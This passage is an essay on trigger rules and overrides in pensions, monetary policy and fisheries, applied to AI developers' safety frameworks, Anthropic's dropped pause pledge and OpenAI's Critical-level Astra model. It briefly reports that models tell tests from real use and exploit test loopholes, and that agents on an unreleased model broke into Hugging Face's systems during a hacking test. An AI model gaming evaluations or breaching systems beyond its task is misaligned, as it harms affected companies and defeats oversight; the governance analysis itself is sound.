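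Smaller steps may help a trigger hold. Sweden switched from making its pension adjustment in one year to spreading it over three. Frequent reviews also keep each step small. If pensions need to fall by half a percent a year, an annual review requires a cut of half a percent each time, while a review every ten years requires a cut of about 5 percent at once. However, some frequent reviews will fall just before an election.

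### Thresholds that nobody reaches

A rule with no overrides may never have been tested. Every three years, officials project the finances of Canada's pension plan 60 years ahead. If they find a shortfall, smaller inflation increases for pensioners should cover half of it and higher contributions the other half. Weaver attributes this rule's survival to its never having been used by 2011. The US Social Security mechanism is even further from being used. It applies only when the main trust fund drops below 20 percent of a year's spending, or about ten weeks of payments, and even then it saves little.

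Rules with distant thresholds are easier to pass into law. In the pension reforms that Weaver studied, politicians usually put off the first painful adjustment, which kept blame away from those who had voted for the rule. A rule may therefore win wide support because it will not bind its supporters.

A strict standard of proof can also keep a trigger from firing when its threshold has been reached. Plum Creek, a timber company, agreed to protect streams on about 1.6 million acres in return for a 30-year permit. One of its triggers required a statistically significant warming of 1°C. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the warming estimate has a standard error of 0.8°C and scientists use a one-sided test at the 10 percent level. They would need to measure a rise of at least 1.03°C, so a true rise of 1°C would set off the trigger slightly less than half the time. The Pacific Rivers Council,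 a conservation group, objected that the plan assumed no harm until scientists could prove harm from small samples and noisy data.

The choice of baseline has a similar effect. *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (2012) lists it among the contentious issues, along with how cautious a trigger should be. If a herd of 5,000 deer has already shrunk to 3,000 when monitoring starts, a trigger set at a 15 percent decline from 3,000 fires at 2,550. A trigger set at the same decline from the original 5,000 would have fired at 4,250.

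Finally, someone may pressure the people who calculate the indicator. Weaver found some suggestion that governments interfered with the projections in the first review of Canada's plan. A minister who obtains a more favorable forecast does not have to override the rule, and the public record shows full compliance. Testing a rule against past disasters can reveal an unreachable threshold, as GAO's work on failed banks did, but it cannot detect an indicator that someone has manipulated.

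### A rule that breaks at a price

In a 1992 model by the economist Susanne Lohmann, the best rule allows for overrides, which so far have mostly looked like failures. People keep the rule in ordinary times and can break it, at a cost, in extreme ones. A government appoints a central banker who cares more about low inflation than it does. It keeps the power to overrule or dismiss the banker, but using that power costs it a fixed amount, c.

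Here is a simplified version. Inflation is π, people expect πᵉ, and a shock reduces output by u. Surprise inflation raises output, and the government would like output to be k above its normal level. The government's loss is

π² + b(π − X)², where X = πᵉ + u + k,

and b is the weight it puts on output. Its preferred inflation rate is bX ÷ (1 + b). The banker puts a smaller weight, a, on output and prefers aX ÷ (1 + a). If the two rates differ by a gap g, overruling the banker would reduce the government's loss by (1 + b)g². The government therefore puts up with any gap smaller than √(c ÷ (1 + b)).

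If b is 1, a is 0.25, k is 2, c is 4.5 and people expect inflation of 0.5 percent, the largest gap the government will accept is 1.5 points.

| Output lost to the shock | Government's preferred inflation | Banker's preferred inflation | Inflation the banker sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 2.25% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 7.5% | 5% | 2% | 3.5% |

In the first two rows the banker ignores the government. In the last row, the banker gives way just far enough that the government no longer gains by overruling. If overruling carried no penalty, people would expect the government to get its way every time, and average inflation would settle at 2 percent with no gain in output. If overruling were impossible, the banker would hold inflation at 2 percent even in a severe slump, when 5 percent would do less harm. A moderate penalty keeps most of the banker's credibility and still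 allows higher inflation in a severe slump.

In this model the government never overrules the banker because the banker gives way first, so there can be unrecorded concessions even when no override has occurred. Bending a rule also becomes more attractive when the public expects it to bend. If people came to expect 4 percent inflation, the banker would have to set 1.5 percent even without a shock, three times the rate in the first row.

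A 1989 New Zealand law gave the Reserve Bank full control over how it ran monetary policy, but the finance minister kept "reserve powers of intervention", according to Graham's *A brief history of monetary policy objectives and independence in New Zealand*. *Legislating for independence*, in the country's online encyclopedia, Te Ara, says the government could override the agreed targets in extreme circumstances.

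The model assumes that everyone can see how large the shock is and that whoever breaks the rule bears the consequences. In real overrides, often neither condition holds. States that fish mackerel, for example, bear too little of the harm from exceeding the advised catch, because rival fleets share it.

### Telling a justified override from a convenient one

Lohmann's model suggests four questions about a particular override:

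1. After the rule was agreed, did something unusual happen that the people bound by it did not control?
2. Would the prescribed response now do more harm than good, judged by the rule's own purpose?
3. Is the departure no larger or longer than the event requires, with a stated way back?
4. Did the people responsible publish their reasons at the time, to someone with the power to refuse?

A justified override should pass all four tests. A painful response is not enough to pass the first two, because the drafters expected the pain and wrote the rule in advance for that reason.

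Switzerland's emergency borrowing during the pandemic does well on these questions, although its result on the third is weaker because Switzerland later extended the repayment deadline. The EU's 2020 suspension of its budget rules does as well on the first two questions but fails the third because it had no fixed end date.

Germany's transfer of pandemic borrowing to a climate fund fails the test because the government showed no connection between the spending and the emergency. In 2008 Germany also increased pensions by suspending a reduction. The government did this publicly and set a date for making up the reduction, but an economic upswing is hardly an emergency, and the reduction existed to hold pensions down. The mackerel quotas fail from the first question on. The fish did move, but a dispute over how to divide the catch does not justify a total larger than the stock can bear.

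Medicare is harder to judge. Congress had a good case on the second question because the formula was bad. But a flaw that appears every year is a reason to rewrite the rule, and Congress instead cancelled the rule's effects for 12 years.

The result of an override is a poor guide to whether it was justified. Austin's override of its Covid-19 stages in July 2020 turned out well, but officials had little evidence for it at the time. The NRC judges emergency declarations by what staff could have known at the time, and the same standard suits overrides.

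Someone not bound by the rule should also answer the questions, and quickly. Germany's constitutional court gave an independent ruling on the climate fund, but almost two years after the transfer.

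## Applying the precedents to AI developers' safety frameworks

Germany's constitutional court could check the climate fund against a written rule and strike the fund down. Outsiders can check AI developers' conduct against their published safety frameworks, but they have less information and cannot annul a decision. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework before the most demanding part could take effect, and OpenAI announced that one of its models had crossed the highest threshold in its own framework.

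### The frameworks as trigger rules

The table describes OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Tests and other evidence, set out in regular risk reports | Automated tests, then a judgement on all the evidence | Early-warning tests |
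| Thresholds | Help with chemical or biological weapons (two levels), capacity for sabotage, automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" |
| Response | Company safeguards, plus stricter ones recommended for the whole industry | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Stronger security and limits on deployment |
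| Who measures | Staff, with outside review in some cases | Staff, with outside tests in some cases | Staff, with some outside tests |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Company governance bodies |
| Exits | Promises to delay apply only in certain competitive situations | May lower safeguards if a rival lacks them | May depend on what other developers do |

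The thresholds describe abilities in words. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, but OpenAI does not define "many". OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance, but passing only suggests that a model may have crossed the threshold.

Like bank capital, one of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement gives a late warning. A model reaches it by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining that pace "for several months". If that means three months, OpenAI would have built about three new generations before the threshold was crossed. OpenAI calls the threshold a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier one, a research agent better than human scientists.

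Anthropic has had trouble defining a similar threshold. In February 2026 it set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one, and it revised the definition in April and July. The July version requires either AI that could replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost or a doubling of the overall pace of progress that AI plausibly caused. The second condition would not be met if AI tools only kept progress at its old pace, even if it would have slowed to half that pace without them. Anthropic chose this definition because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. That aim is coherent, but two revisions in five months make it very hard for outsiders to hold the company to the threshold.

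### What Anthropic took from biosafety

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) borrowed the idea of preparing numbered sets of safeguards before dangerous work starts from biosafety levels. The first policy, in 2023, used the same label for a model and its safeguards. A 2024 revision separated the two, much as biologists distinguish an organism's risk group from a laboratory's biosafety level.

A microbiologist who orders a culture of tuberculosis bacteria already knows that it belongs in group 3, but a developer learns most of what a model can do by testing it after training, when someone could already steal it. An altered virus is a closer comparison, because researchers have to predict its danger from its parents. Developers can similarly extrapolate from earlier models, and Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the next threshold. Anthropic dropped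 that figure in 2024 because the science of testing could not support a precise number.

Unlike bacteria, AI models may also behave differently because someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

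Biologists could specify level 4 laboratories because they knew which organisms would go in them. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and asks instead for a strong argument that a model is safe. This resembles a laboratory's risk assessment for each experiment, except that a biosafety committee needs outside approval to weaken the safeguards. Anthropic's board can change the company's policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help oversee the company.

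### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0, of February 24, 2026.

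Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons the same day. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but its uncertainty weakened its case, and political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness. It also doubted that one company could meet the highest requirements. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

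Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It still credited the old policy with some successes. The need to meet ASL-3 had pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version.

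The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable AI and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It will also delay if all its serious rivals have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. No promise covers a close race in which one rival has poor safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change. Missing safeguards used to be enough to require a pause, but the promises now apply only if Anthropic also has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, which it concedes it will often lack. In April it added that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

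In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee giving personal views pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments. The employee conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had told him exactly that more than a dozen times. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no developer's promises are worth anything. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards.

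The employee is right about the wording, but other people also act on what a commitment leads them to expect. Like the families who built on the flood plain, anyone who joined the company or argued against regulation because of the pledge cannot easily undo that decision. To its credit, Anthropic announced the change openly and explained it. But rivals' behaviour was a foreseeable problem in 2023, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Nobody outside the company had the power to refuse the change.

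A smaller revision, Version 2.2, removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. It was dated May 14, 2025, the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that theft by a few employees would add little. That may be correct, but an outside review would have made the argument more credible.

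### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser.

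A separate event in July had already slowed OpenAI's work. Agents running on another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills.

| What the 2025 framework called for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back its largest run until August 28, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
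| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, with no penalty) | Was still rewriting it on August 18, then judged Astra by the 2025 thresholds |
| Set a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard | Reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, but gave no pass mark |
| Sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release | Limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities, added monitoring, and judged the safeguards sufficient |

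OpenAI slowed development but did not halt it. It could argue that it specified its Critical safeguards during August and was then free to continue. The framework had put off specifying those safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI met that condition. The two-week pause is also weak evidence that the threshold worked, because OpenAI attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident.

The threshold did have some effect. After August 7, OpenAI monitored every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security to the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many tasks stayed on hold until they met the new standard, and that monitoring took about 20 percent of the computing power it covered. As at a nuclear plant, staff are expected to act when they are uncertain. For the most serious alerts, they are expected to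 pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI published the refusal rate without showing how much protection it provides. If each attempt to trick the model had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring, so the risk could be much lower than that. Without a pass mark, readers cannot tell which result would have delayed the release.

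OpenAI made all of these judgements itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent bodies to evaluate Astra before deployment, but the framework did not require their consent. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. The company began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes it as the company's first model at the Critical level.

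Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links OpenAI's rewrite of its safety framework to models approaching or reaching Critical thresholds. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to do this, so the timing alone is not evidence of evasion. Outsiders can check whether the new version still calls for a halt in the same circumstances.

### Do the precedents transfer?

The argument that these precedents apply to AI developers rests partly on Karnofsky's point that people can adopt if-then commitments before they agree about the risk. The first US guidelines on genetic engineering support this, since they set containment levels without a record of accidents to go on. Developers could also tighten a rough first rule as they learn. Anthropic's eight revisions to its framework since 2023 are mixed evidence for this. It dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, then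 gave its trust the power to request outside reviews in April.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) identifies other practices to copy from nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure protection. These fields all rely on duties to notify, shared procedures and standing bodies that bring the parties together, none of which requires an accurate forecast of the harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear events, for instance, lets countries understand a report without having to agree on terms during an accident.

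He also explains why AI is a harder case. General-purpose models can cause many kinds of harm, so the boundaries between categories are vague. Failures could be too severe and too fast for institutions to learn from them as regulators did elsewhere. Other fields also built trust over decades, often after a disaster, whereas AI developers and governments would have to build it before one happens. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate negotiations in which players had to jointly contribute enough money to avert a catastrophe. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. Anthropic's trouble persuading others with ambiguous test results fits this finding.

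These objections apply most strongly to copying numerical thresholds from other fields. Fisheries scientists can test a threshold against decades of catches, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Some precedents also lacked data, though. No US nuclear plant has declared a General Emergency since the present scheme began, and the pandemic bonds depended on estimates of very rare events. The lack of an outside authority is a separate problem, because a developer has a commercial interest in the results of its own tests however good those tests are. A government could assign the testing to someone else without waiting for better science.

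### What exists and what is only proposed

| Lesson from other fields | Company policy now | Law now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside measurement | Outside review or testing in some cases | EU code of practice asks for outside evaluation, with exceptions | Third parties that decide whether a safety case is adequate |
| Resources committed in advance | Anthropic's public safety goals, which are not binding | No reserve or bond in the main AI laws | Bonds that developers forfeit if they fail to act |
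| Ramps | OpenAI's High and Critical levels, and staged access to Astra | Mostly fixed definitions of serious incidents | Earlier, milder thresholds for automated research |
| Written exits | Clauses at all three companies | California lets developers change their frameworks if they publish reasons | A public registry of response plans |
| Competitors' conduct | Grounds for weaker safeguards or for not pausing | Common disclosure duties | Common safety requirements for all leading developers |

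California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish their reasons within 30 days. A developer therefore has more to lose by breaking its framework than by rewriting it. Anthropic complies with the law through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can keep the more ambitious *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary.

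Laws also contain triggers for reporting incidents, but *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that most of them require harm to have occurred. Gomez and colleagues interpret SB 53 as covering the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) only if the theft results in death, injury or property damage. The developer may know about the theft long before anyone can trace damage to it. WHO's rules, by contrast, require a country to report a single case of smallpox.

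Gomez and colleagues applied their eight-step test to ten incidents. Five qualified for international escalation and two for an alert, but the test discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a warning that others had failed to pass on. So even a design meant to catch near misses can overlook some. For harms that build up gradually, such as psychological dependence on chatbots, they propose watching for an abnormal change in their rate, as banks do with fraud losses.

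Under Mengesha's registry, developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans with a public authority, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what money they had set aside. They could lose a bond if they failed to act, and, as with Jamaica's catastrophe bond, someone else would already hold the money. Someone would still have to decide whether the developer had met its trigger, which is harder to establish than a hurricane's air pressure.

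A developer would object that a bond punishes it for restraint that its rivals do not share. OpenAI's framework addresses this by letting the company lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a comparable model without similar protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and the rival at 3, OpenAI could fall to 4 and still meet the last condition, so its minimum would depend on the least careful developer.

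Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) contains a different check, requiring both the board and the trust to approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role in a decision to proceed. Neither company needs the agreement of anyone who bears the risk but has no stake in the competition. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to govern all the leading developers, with national rules similar enough to prevent a race to the bottom. The mackerel states have had a common scientific adviser for years and still have not agreed how to divide the burden of limiting their catches.
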